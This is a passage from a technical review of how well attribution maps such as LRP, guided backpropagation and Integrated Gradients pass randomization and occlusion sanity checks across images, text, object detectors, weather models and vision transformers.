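In the two-unit example, subtracting class B from class A after four layers leaves (0.0081, −0.0081), and the positive part is (0.0081, 0). Scaled up to full brightness, the map correctly marks the first unit. After 16 layers, the difference would be about 0.000000004. Numbers in the usual 32-bit format are precise to roughly seven digits, so rounding errors would be larger than the difference itself. Subtraction can make the remaining difference visible, but it can't recover information already lost to convergence. Sixt and colleagues also conclude that the underlying problem remains on VGG-16.

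Contrastive Excitation Backprop subtracts earlier. In the final fully connected layer, it replaces the matrix $Z^+$ with $Z^+-N^+$, where $N^+$ is the same matrix computed from weights with reversed signs. This puts negative entries into one layer and makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but all the layers below still use non-negative matrices. Because these steps are linear, passing a difference down gives the same result as passing down two vectors and subtracting the maps. The method is therefore closely related to the reversed-weights version of contrastive LRP and has the same weakness. Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become class-insensitive again in a network with more fully connected layers.

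*EVO-LRP* (2025), which tunes the LRP rules with an evolutionary search, still uses this idea. It subtracts a map for all classes from the map for one class to isolate what is specific to that class. Given the rank-1 result, it is worth checking how large that difference is before scaling it up.

### The right object for any answer

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* seemed to contradict this. It tested attribution methods on a network that answers questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as what shape an object has. Because the scenes are artificial, ground-truth masks of the relevant objects exist. The $z^+$ rule highlighted the right objects particularly well, and the researchers suggested that convergence might become a problem only in very deep networks.

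Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.47 per cent accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. The map for a wrong answer, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", looked the same as the map for the right answer, but changing the question moved the map to other objects.

The network's design explains the difference. It joins a numerical code for the question to the image features from every pair of positions, and it is trained to match the two. Features of the object the question asks about then produce stronger activations in later layers. These activations enter the $z^+$ shares, so the question affects the map through the forward pass, without relying on the output.

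The good scores against the masks were therefore genuine, but they show only that the map locates the object the question is about, not that it explains the answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that someone could retrain the final layers to output "sphere" for every cube, and the map would not reveal the change.

### The same failure in a 2026 method

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, obtain non-negative matrices in a different way. They use the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)=\max(a,b)-b$ to rewrite a trained ReLU network, without changing its output, as the difference between two networks that have no negative weights. Their method, SplitLRP, then applies LRP-ε to both networks. LRP-ε normally allows negative shares of relevance, but with non-negative weights and activations it behaves like the $z^+$ rule.

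They replaced the weights of the last three layers of VGG-16 with random numbers and compared the maps:

| Method | Rank correlation | HOG correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | about 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| DeconvNet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

SplitLRP completely ignores the last three layers when measured by rank correlation, but SSIM alone would make it look more sensitive to them than DeepLIFT. A change in brightness, which a rank-1 matrix allows, could account for this. If one map is a copy of the other multiplied by $k$, the rank correlation is 1, but the SSIM, leaving out its small constants, is $\left(2k/(1+k^2)\right)^2$, or 0.64 for a map twice as bright and 0.36 for one three times as bright.

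Zimmermann and Loho attribute the failure to gradients that explode when all the weights are non-negative, making changes in the last layers insignificant. The rank-1 theorem shows more precisely that the direction of the relevance is lost. It also fits their observation that maps taken at a later layer changed slightly more, since fewer matrices had mixed the relevance by then.

Two other methods in the same study, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, use the same pair of networks but subtract an offset at each backward step. Their rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.73. As in DeepLIFT, this subtraction makes the map depend on the last layers.

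A localization test did not reveal SplitLRP's failure. In one version, the brightest pixel of the SplitLRP map lay inside the object in 87 per cent of images, compared with 68 per cent for an ordinary LRP map at the input.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem covers the $z^+$ rule, and therefore Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop. For PatternAttribution and the αβ rule with a positive β, the evidence for convergence comes from measurements, so a different network or set of patterns could converge more slowly.

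In convolutional layers, convergence is also partly local. Units at distant positions take input from separate patches, so their columns are orthogonal and their relevance doesn't mix. With 1 by 1 filters, relevance never mixes between positions. Overlapping filters do mix it, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does. This is why the composite rule can still shift relevance from the dog to the cat.

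Ignoring the last layers may do little harm in some uses. Sixt and colleagues give the example of researchers who used the $z^+$ rule to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease, and it affects the whole brain, so a scan seldom contains evidence for a competing answer. The same LRP rules can also do well in occlusion tests. But if a scan showed two features and the last layers alone decided which of them counted, the $z^+$ map would look the same whichever one the network had learned to use.

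## The same randomization tests on other tasks and other kinds of network

A failed randomization test may reflect the task as well as the attribution method. Adebayo and colleagues ran their tests mainly on photographs with one main object and on images of digits and clothes against a blank background. Other researchers have since repeated the tests on sentences, weather forecasts, object detectors and pictures with two objects.

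### When only one thing in the picture can matter

The objection that similar maps may both be correct applies most clearly to MNIST, where each image contains only a digit. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) suspected that ImageNet has a similar problem, since many of its photographs show a single centred object that matches the label.

They express the objection as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The map $S$ depends on the image $X$ and on the model $M$, which is either trained or random. The task $T$ determines both the images and what the trained model learns, so the graph contains the path $M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S$. Statisticians call this a back-door path, and it can distort an estimate of how $M$ affects $S$. The standard remedy is to make the comparison within each task and then average:

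$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one. The 2018 weight test is the special case that includes only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

"Confounding" is a stronger word than the argument needs. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the confounding path through $X$. The formula is mainly useful because it makes the task explicit. The difference between the two maps may be almost zero on one task and large on another, so a result on one task may not hold on others. But averaging over tasks also makes the test easier to pass, because one task with a large difference is normally enough to make the average differ from zero.

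### Pictures with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should use only part of what a random network responds to. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition, and both reached an accuracy of 0.99. For the same picture, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. The maps from a random network looked different from both.

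For photographs, they paired small ImageNet pictures, one from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and "banana", and the other from a group that included "baboon" and "payphone". The pictures' positions varied at random, and the label was always the class of the picture from the first group. A pretrained ResNet-18, fine-tuned on these pairs, reached a test accuracy of about 0.77. For a pair with an espresso and a baboon, both methods' maps from this network covered only the espresso. The maps from a random ResNet-18, and from the pretrained one without fine-tuning, covered both pictures.

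In another experiment, Yona and Greenfeld used ordinary digits but changed the task, training a network to distinguish whole digits from digits with one half missing. The trained network's guided backpropagation map of a whole digit clearly differed from a random network's map.

Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned. This contradicts the 2018 paper's strongest claim, as did the correction to its code. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass and that the test gives no reason to prefer either. However, they judged the maps by eye and reported no similarity scores.

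Yona and Greenfeld's experiments also don't address the failure that Sixt and colleagues found on VGG-16 when only the last layers were random. A network trained to name digits can learn to filter out the added shapes in its early and middle layers. Guided backpropagation would then leave the shapes out of its map whichever logit it started from. Yona and Greenfeld never randomized the last layers alone, and they drew maps only for the predicted or true label. Their closest comparison was with the pretrained ResNet-18, but fine-tuning usually changes the earlier layers as well. One test would be to draw the fine-tuned network's "banana" map of the espresso and the baboon, which should cover the espresso too if guided backpropagation is class-insensitive.

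### Sentences

Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared Inception with BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They applied cascading randomization to both networks, with ten random trials per layer, and drew Integrated Gradients maps with and without multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline. On images, the maps without the multiplication looked random from the third layer onwards, while those with it still showed the picture. On text, both versions stopped resembling the originals once the first layer was randomized, with a median cosine similarity close to zero.

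Text maps involve an extra step. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called its embedding. These numbers mean nothing to a reader one by one, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up their attributions to get one score per token:

$$s_t=\sum_d(e_{td}-e'_{td})\,g_{td}$$

Here $e_{td}$ is the $d$-th number in the embedding of token $t$, $e'_{td}$ is its baseline, and $g_{td}$ is the average gradient along the path. According to Kokhlikyan and colleagues, the result occurs because the embeddings have small variance and because positive and negative terms cancel in the sum.

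A short calculation shows what the multiplication can still contribute. If the gradients of a random network are independent of the input and of each other, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical size of a token's score is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb E[s_t^2]}=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_d(e_{td}-e'_{td})^2}$$

The input affects this size only through the distance between the token's embedding and its baseline. If all the tokens are about equally far from their baselines, the multiplication produces no pattern. The same formula holds for a pixel's three colour values, but with a black baseline the distance measures brightness, which varies greatly across a picture.

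Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that maps are more sensitive to random weights on text than on images, but they based this on SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they computed rank correlations for both, the median was near zero on images as well, whether or not the maps were multiplied by the input. The evidence therefore better supports the narrower claim that a random language model's map contains no visible outline that a reader could mistake for an explanation.

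### Object detectors

An object detector gives each object it finds in a picture a class and a box. An attribution method can explain the class score or any of the box's four coordinates. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each on three detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It randomized the detectors' weights in stages, starting with the last layers.

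They measured SSIM and scored the maps on six visual criteria, using 15 detections. A combination gained a point if, for example, the map's texture changed, and lost one if the random network's map looked like an edge detector's output or contained artefacts such as a checkerboard pattern. With a bonus point for meeting any criterion, the highest possible score was 7. The SmoothGrad versions scored the same as the methods they were based on.

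| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. But guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. Guided backpropagation's score of 7 on that detector is therefore a score for the plain gradient, and is not evidence that the modified rule works better on newer detectors.

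Faster R-CNN's low score for guided backpropagation has a different cause. With random weights, the map showed a checkerboard pattern that shifted across the picture. SSIM stayed high because the texture was similar, so this doesn't mean that the map kept marking the same object.

The paper also reports the weight test inconsistently. Its results section says all the methods passed because the highlighted pixels, texture and SSIM changed, but its conclusion says only EfficientDet-D0 passed and the maps for SSD were insensitive to the weights. Part of the problem is that some of the six criteria are based on how a random network's map looks, while the original test compares that map with the trained network's, and a map can change completely but still look like the output of an edge detector.

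For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a version of SSD on sonar images of marine debris with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates. They stopped training when the model's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, reached 80 per cent on the training images. No method failed, but the maps changed more for some objects than for others. The map for a chain changed substantially, while others changed mainly in intensity and texture. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore suggest running the tests separately for each class.

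### Weather forecasts

Weather models don't predict classes, so *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) explained single numbers in the forecasts of Aurora, a Microsoft weather model. Each attribution map shows which parts of the globe influenced one number. The three numbers were temperature over the North Atlantic, humidity over the tropical Pacific, and average humidity over part of the Alps at a height of about 1,500 metres. Five sets of random weights for each number gave 15 runs per method.

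When all the weights were random, the maps from Integrated Gradients, RISE and ViT-CX became almost constant in all 15 runs. RISE and ViT-CX cover parts of the input and measure the change in the output. The gradient maps became almost constant in 10 runs, and their mean Pearson correlation with the trained model's maps was 0.009. The spatial energy of the maps, which reflects how much structure they contain, fell to between 0.006 and 0.07 per cent of its original value. In the cascading version, all the methods collapsed completely only once the randomization reached the encoder, the part of Aurora that first processes the input.

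This is an easy way to pass because, if a random model's forecast hardly responds to its input, any method that measures the response will produce an almost empty map, which can't resemble the original. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar result on a completely random ResNet-50, where LIME and a version of SHAP gave constant maps and the similarity was set to zero by convention. Spatial energy also depends on the size of the scores, so a map whose scores shrank ten-thousandfold would have a tiny energy ratio even if its pattern stayed the same. Koprolin and colleagues report that the correlations were no higher than for spatial noise, but they give a figure only for the gradient. They call their checks necessary but preliminary.

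Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, used better controls. Their model was a graph network, in which points on the globe exchange information along a fixed set of connections. They randomized all its weights at once, with five different seeds, and explained two forecasts for Hurricane Laura in 2020, 50 forecasts picked at random and 50 with especially large errors. They then made four comparisons:

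- the trained model's map with those of the random models
- the random models' maps with each other
- the trained model's map with the input
- the random models' maps with the input

The second comparison, between two random networks, provides a baseline that the 2018 tests lacked. The two networks share an architecture and an input, so their maps may be somewhat alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights. If the method ignored the weights, the first two comparisons would give the same result. For Integrated Gradients, the trained model's map was less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to each other. This held for both Laura forecasts and for the larger sets. Gradient times input was about as sensitive.

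Lucatelli and colleagues used Pearson correlation rather than rank correlation. Each forecast depends mainly on nearby points, so most of the roughly 4.8 million input values get scores near zero, which would inflate a rank correlation much as the black pixels did on MNIST.

The maps had almost no spatial correlation with the input. The tool also ranks 166 input fields, such as temperature at a given height and time, by their total absolute attribution. This ranking did resemble one based on the size of the fields' values. To check whether it merely reflected those sizes, Lucatelli and colleagues replaced each field with its average and measured how much the forecast changed. The attributions predicted these changes better than the size of the inputs did.

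Integrated Gradients did fairly well here despite its poor reputation in randomization tests. The choice of measure may partly explain this. Pearson correlation keeps the signs of the attributions, and on photographs, Integrated Gradients attributions had also changed strongly under randomization when researchers kept the signs.

### A vision transformer and the choice of measure

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) built a small vision transformer for medical images that computes evidence for each class at each of 196 patches. Each class's logit is the average of its evidence over the patches, so the patch values serve as an attribution map without a separate attribution method. Angelakis compared these maps before and after randomizing all the weights, using four images from each of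 seven datasets.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

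Attention rollout traces how strongly the patches attend to one another across the layers. The model's own map hardly changed when measured by cosine similarity, but its highest-ranked patches overlapped with the random model's only about as much as expected by chance, which is about 10 per cent.

Angelakis explains that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values. Suppose two maps have unrelated patterns, and in both the standard deviation of the scores is a fraction $c$ of their mean. Then their cosine similarity is approximately

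$$\cos(a,b)\approx\frac{1}{1+c^2}$$

With $c=0.2$, this gives 0.96, so two such maps can reach the score in the table without agreeing on which patches matter. Subtracting each map's mean first, as Pearson correlation does, would remove this effect.

Angelakis also describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method by every measure, but the table doesn't support this. Integrated Gradients has the lowest cosine similarity but the second-highest rank correlation and overlap. Of its 20 or so highest-ranked patches, four or five were still in that group after randomization, compared with about two expected by chance. These differences come from only 28 images, so they are a weak basis for ranking the methods.

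*Playing the network backward* omits SSIM because structure from the input can keep it high after randomization. The paper instead reports HOG correlation and the rank correlation of absolute values, but the image still affects the absolute values.

### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Researchers now use a similar control for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild another network's activations from a few active units at a time, in the hope that each unit represents a recognizable feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature was active. In the larger models, these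 predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models. Features from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 in a test of editing facts through the features, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Both groups criticize the scores but don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing. By contrast, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), scores that match features to labelled concepts in images clearly separated trained autoencoders from an untrained one and from random activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*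 (2025) recommends comparisons with random networks for interpretability methods in general, but calls correcting the false findings they reveal a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may still fit a trained network equally well.

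## When maps that fail the weight test do better under occlusion

Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did badly in the parameter randomization test, in which researchers replaced a network's top layers with random ones. The same methods can do well in an occlusion test, in which the experimenter covers the regions that a map ranks highest. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, ran both tests on the same networks and got nearly opposite rankings of the methods. They attributed the disagreement mostly to flaws in the parameter randomization test. Several of them, including Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek, had helped to introduce LRP.

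### Opposite rankings on the same networks

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three pretrained convolutional classifiers: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For the randomization test, Binder and colleagues randomized the weights from the final fully connected layer down towards the input, one block at a time in ResNet-50. At each step they scaled the maps so that each had an average squared score of 1, then computed the SSIM between the new map and the trained network's map. Adebayo and colleagues had instead scaled by the largest score, which depends on a single extreme pixel.

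The occlusion test took the 30 square patches of each photograph with the highest average attribution, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, and replaced them one after another with the same patches from a blurred copy, tracking the softmax score. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered photograph is a less unusual input for the network than one with patches of random pixels.

Randomizing the weights changed the maps from the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients much more than those from guided backpropagation. But guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed all three methods under occlusion.

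### How noise lowers the similarity score

Part of the explanation lies in the SSIM formula. If maps $A$ and $B$ are independent noise, their expected covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero, which leaves only $C_2$ in the numerator of the factor that compares patterns. The other factor, for average brightness, can't exceed 1 in absolute value, because $2\mu_A\mu_B$ is never larger than $\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$. With zero covariance, therefore,

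$$|\mathrm{SSIM}|\le\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

For maps scaled to lie between −1 and 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0036. If the scores in both windows have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is about 0.04. A program that outputs fresh noise for every network would therefore pass with close to the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, so changing the measure doesn't remove the problem.

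Noise can also hide a complete failure. Suppose that a method always produces the same pattern, whatever the weights, and adds new noise to it for each network. Let the pattern have variance $s^2$ and the noise $n^2$. Ignoring the small constants and assuming equal means, the SSIM between two of its maps is about

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

Without noise, the score is 1 and the method fails. The score falls to 0.5 when there is as much noise as pattern, and to 0.1 when there is nine times as much noise as pattern, although the pattern still contains no information about the weights.

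Binder and colleagues think gradient methods benefit from this effect. They cite earlier research finding that gradients in deep ReLU networks vary between inputs much like random noise. This noise carries over to gradient times input and, to a lesser degree, to Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

However, the theorem shows that noise is enough for a good score, not that the gradient scores well because of noise. The gradient is the exact derivative of the network's output. Replacing the trained weights with random ones changes that derivative, so the map should change too. The objection is stronger against rankings of methods. If one method's SSIM is 0.1 and another's is 0.3, the difference may reflect only how grainy their maps are.

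### Averaging the noise away

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the noise before comparing the maps. Their smooth version of the test averages the trained network's maps for 50 copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. It does the same for the randomized network, then computes the SSIM between the two averages.

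The SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad maps rose strongly on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50), while that of guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule barely changed. This supports the claim that noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were.

But the comparison changed little. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap.

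The smooth test averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a photograph, which is the SmoothGrad method, so it no longer evaluates the plain gradient that an engineer would look at. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the noise is arguably a property of the method that a test should not hide. Averaging over 50 copies also takes 50 times as much computation. The scores were still changing with fewer copies, while 300 copies gave almost the same result as 50.

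### What random top layers leave unchanged

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map *should* stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomized. The network is then $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ for the random layers above them. If $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map therefore gives that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. These shared zeros make the two maps more alike, much as the black background did on MNIST.

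They illustrate this with a VGG-16 in which they randomized everything above layer 12, using five random seeds. In the LRP maps, a lake, a patch of grass and bare skin had little relevance before and after randomization, while a hat, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out both times. The lake and the grass also had low values in a map of the total activation at layer 12, so the lower layers had already filtered them out.

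The argument holds for pixels that the lower layers ignore completely, but it doesn't determine how similar the rest of the map should be. The illustration is also less convincing because its LRP maps used a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, most strongly in the early layers. Chains of purely positive rules lose information about the last layers, so some of the similarity may come from LRP rather than from the network. Covering the lake and then the flagstick, and measuring the random network's output each time, would separate the two causes.

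Skip connections preserve more. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to its own input, $h+F(h)$, so randomizing the weights in $F$ leaves $h$ intact. Near a given image, the output is then roughly the sum of two parts,

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x)$$

where $\theta_R$ stands for the random weights and $B$ doesn't depend on them. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer in the last block of ResNet-34 and plotted all 1,000 logits before and after for three photographs. The two sets of logits were clearly correlated. LRP can show how much relevance passes through each path. The larger part went through the skip connection and hardly changed, while the smaller part, through the random weights, changed a great deal. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented a network whose output had not.

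This explains high similarity when one layer inside the network is random and the rest is trained. It applies less well to cascading randomization, which starts with the classification layer. Hedström and colleagues found that the ImageNet accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to about 0.001 after the first step, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The networks' predictions had therefore changed completely, even though most of their features had not.

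### Why strong channels stay strong

Another theorem in the same paper applies to ReLU networks without skip connections too. Take a unit in the lowest random layer. It multiplies the activations from the trained layer below by random weights and adds them up. Divide these activations into a strong group $L$ and a weak group $S$, such that every strong one is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. The groups contribute

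$$T_L=\sum_{i\in L}w_ix_i,\qquad T_S=\sum_{i\in S}w_ix_i$$

If the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so are both sums. Their standard deviations are in the ratio

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i^2}{\sum_{i\in L}x_i^2}}\;\le\;\frac1K\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{|L|}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|L|$ are the sizes of the groups. The ratio $T_S/T_L$ then follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and

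$$P\left(\frac{T_S}{T_L}\ge1\right)=\frac1\pi\arctan\gamma$$

With groups of equal size and $K=5$, $\gamma$ is at most 0.2 and the probability at most 6.3 per cent.

The 6.3 per cent limit holds only given that $T_L$ is positive, a condition that the proof mentions but the theorem's wording leaves out. The theorem refers to the event $0<T_L\le T_S$, in which the strong group's contribution is positive and the weak group's is at least as large. But $T_S/T_L$ also exceeds 1 when both sums are negative and $T_S$ is further below zero, and by symmetry this case accounts for half of the 6.3 per cent. The event in the theorem therefore has a probability of at most 3.1 per cent. The argument still holds, since the correct probability is smaller.

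The relative size of the groups matters more. These are the upper limits for $K=5$:

| Weak activations per strong one | Weak sum at least as large, given $T_L>0$ | Weak sum larger in absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 12.1% | 24.2% |
| 25 | 25% | 50% |

The strong group may lose its advantage when there are 25 weak activations for each strong one. Binder and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities from real activations in their three networks. They compared the strongest 5, 10 or 15 per cent in each layer with the weakest 10 to 50 per cent and found low probabilities. One reason is that at least 30 per cent of the activations are zero in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The comparison leaves out the activations in between, which could also compete with the strongest ones.

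The theorem concerns the size of a contribution, not its sign. Under random weights, $T_L$ is as likely to be negative as positive. A bright region of $\phi$ will probably stay important, but it may count for the class in one random network and against it in another. Maps of absolute values should therefore stay more alike than signed maps, and Binder and colleagues say the test misleads most when researchers discard the signs.

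The step from activations to attribution maps is less secure. It assumes that when two inputs contribute positively to the same unit, the larger contribution receives at least as much attribution as the smaller one. Binder and colleagues prove this for gradient times input, Shapley values (the averages behind SHAP) and one family of LRP rules. They don't prove it for guided backpropagation, whose backward signal depends on the weights and on which units are active, but not on how active they are. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the guided backpropagation result, one of the two that prompted the paper. It does cover gradient times input, but that method's maps changed a great deal in the experiments, so noise or changing signs must have outweighed the effect there.

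### What the occlusion test rewards

The occlusion result would be decisive only if occlusion were a reliable test. Binder and colleagues admit that it is imperfect, because a partly blurred photograph is implausible too and covering the patches another way would give different scores. In its favour, they point out that it tests the trained model people will use, whereas the randomization test examines a model nobody would deploy. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the published measures of explanation quality into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

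This occlusion test probably favoured guided backpropagation because it replaced parts of the image with blurred copies. Blurring a smooth patch of sky barely changes it, so the replacement can hardly lower the output. The replacement has the largest effect where there are edges and texture, which are also what guided backpropagation marks. An edge filter might have scored well for the same reason, but the comparison included only gradient methods, guided backpropagation and LRP.

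Averaging the attribution over each patch also penalizes noisy maps. If the scores in a patch alternate between positive and negative, they cancel, and the patch may rank low even if the network relies on it. Noise can therefore hurt a method in the occlusion test, even though it can help in the randomization test.

A method can do well under occlusion and still ignore the last layers, because a map that marks the main object for every class also finds the right patches for the predicted class. An experimenter could test for this by covering the patches that the map for a *different* class ranks highest. If the score for the predicted class fell just as far, the map would have located the object without explaining the choice of class.

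Binder and colleagues accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check of whether random weights affect a map at all, but not as a way to rank methods that pass. This is a reasonable position, but it doesn't resolve the problem with guided backpropagation. Their arguments explain why a faithful map might change only partly when the top layers are random, but not why it would stay identical when the last layer is random, as Sixt and colleagues found for guided backpropagation on VGG-16.

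### Starting at the input, or measuring entropy

One remedy is to randomize the layers from the input upwards, so that the trained features disappear first. Hedström and colleagues tried both orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after the first step either way, but the maps of every method changed more when the randomization started at the input. This included the maps from guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, which had hardly changed when the top layers were randomized. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

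Hedström and colleagues take the larger changes as a sign that randomizing layers from the input up works better. But guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule depend mainly on the early layers, so their maps should change when those layers are randomized. A method could also pass this version of the test even if it ignored the last layers completely. The original order, which starts at the output, is still better for testing whether a map can explain why the network chose one class over another.

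Their efficient version of the test avoids both the order of the layers and the comparison of two maps. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. To do this, it sorts the pixels of a map $e$ into 100 bins by their scores and computes the entropy

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{b}p_b\log p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. The result of the test is the relative increase from the trained network's map $e$ to the random network's map $\hat e$:

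$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Suppose there are four bins, with 70 per cent of the pixels in the trained network's map in one bin and 10 per cent in each of the others. The entropy is 0.94. If the pixels in the random network's map are spread evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39, and $q$ is 0.47. A method that outputs random noise scores about 0, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomization, but it would get an almost perfect score on the original test.

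Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten attribution methods and a random control, using ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was consistently best, and the rankings differed strongly from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. The random control ranked lower than before, but in some settings it still ranked above LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

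The entropy of a histogram doesn't depend on where the pixels are, which is a serious weakness. If a random network gave the same scores to entirely different pixels, $q$ would be 0 although the map had changed completely. If a method kept every pixel in the same order of importance but stretched the contrast, $q$ might rise. The test also relies on a random network producing a more complex map. The constant LIME map of a random ResNet-50 has an entropy of 0, so $q$ would be −1, its lowest possible value, unless the original map was also constant.

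To find out whether the new tests were more reliable, Hedström and colleagues disturbed the inputs and the weights. A reliable test should give nearly the same results after a tiny disturbance and different ones after a large one. They combined these requirements into a score between 0 and 1. Averaged over four groups of attribution methods and two networks or datasets per row, the scores were:

| Images | Original test | Smooth test | Efficient test |
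|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion MNIST | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The original test did not have the highest score in any of the 16 individual comparisons, but the improvement over it on ImageNet is negligible. A reliability score also can't show that a test measures the right thing, since a consistent test can still miss a change in where the important pixels are.

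### Both tests on a vision transformer

*Playing the network backward* describes attribution as a game in which two players route the output score back through a network. It cites Binder and colleagues when it rejects SSIM, but for a reason other than their objection about noise. That objection also applies to the rank correlation it uses instead.

Its results allow a direct comparison of randomization and occlusion on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, with 565 photographs. The occlusion measure tracks the output as the experimenter alters pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and lower values are better. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, and AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers.

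| Method | Rank correlation after randomization | HOG correlation after randomization | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.003 | 0.041 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 0.038 | 7.02 |
| LRP-γ | 0.027 | 0.234 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 0.176 | 6.43 |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | 0.454 | 0.469 | 6.97 |

The first and last rows show the same conflict that Binder and colleagues found. The gradient map changes almost completely under random weights but does worst under occlusion, while the αβ map keeps much of its structure and does better. LRP-γ, however, does well on both tests, with a rank correlation near zero and the second-best occlusion score. So a map that changes greatly under random weights can still be a good guide to what the trained network uses. The similarity between the αβ maps before and after randomization may be somewhat inflated, because the layers that compute the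 transformer's attention kept their trained weights even in the "fully" randomized network.

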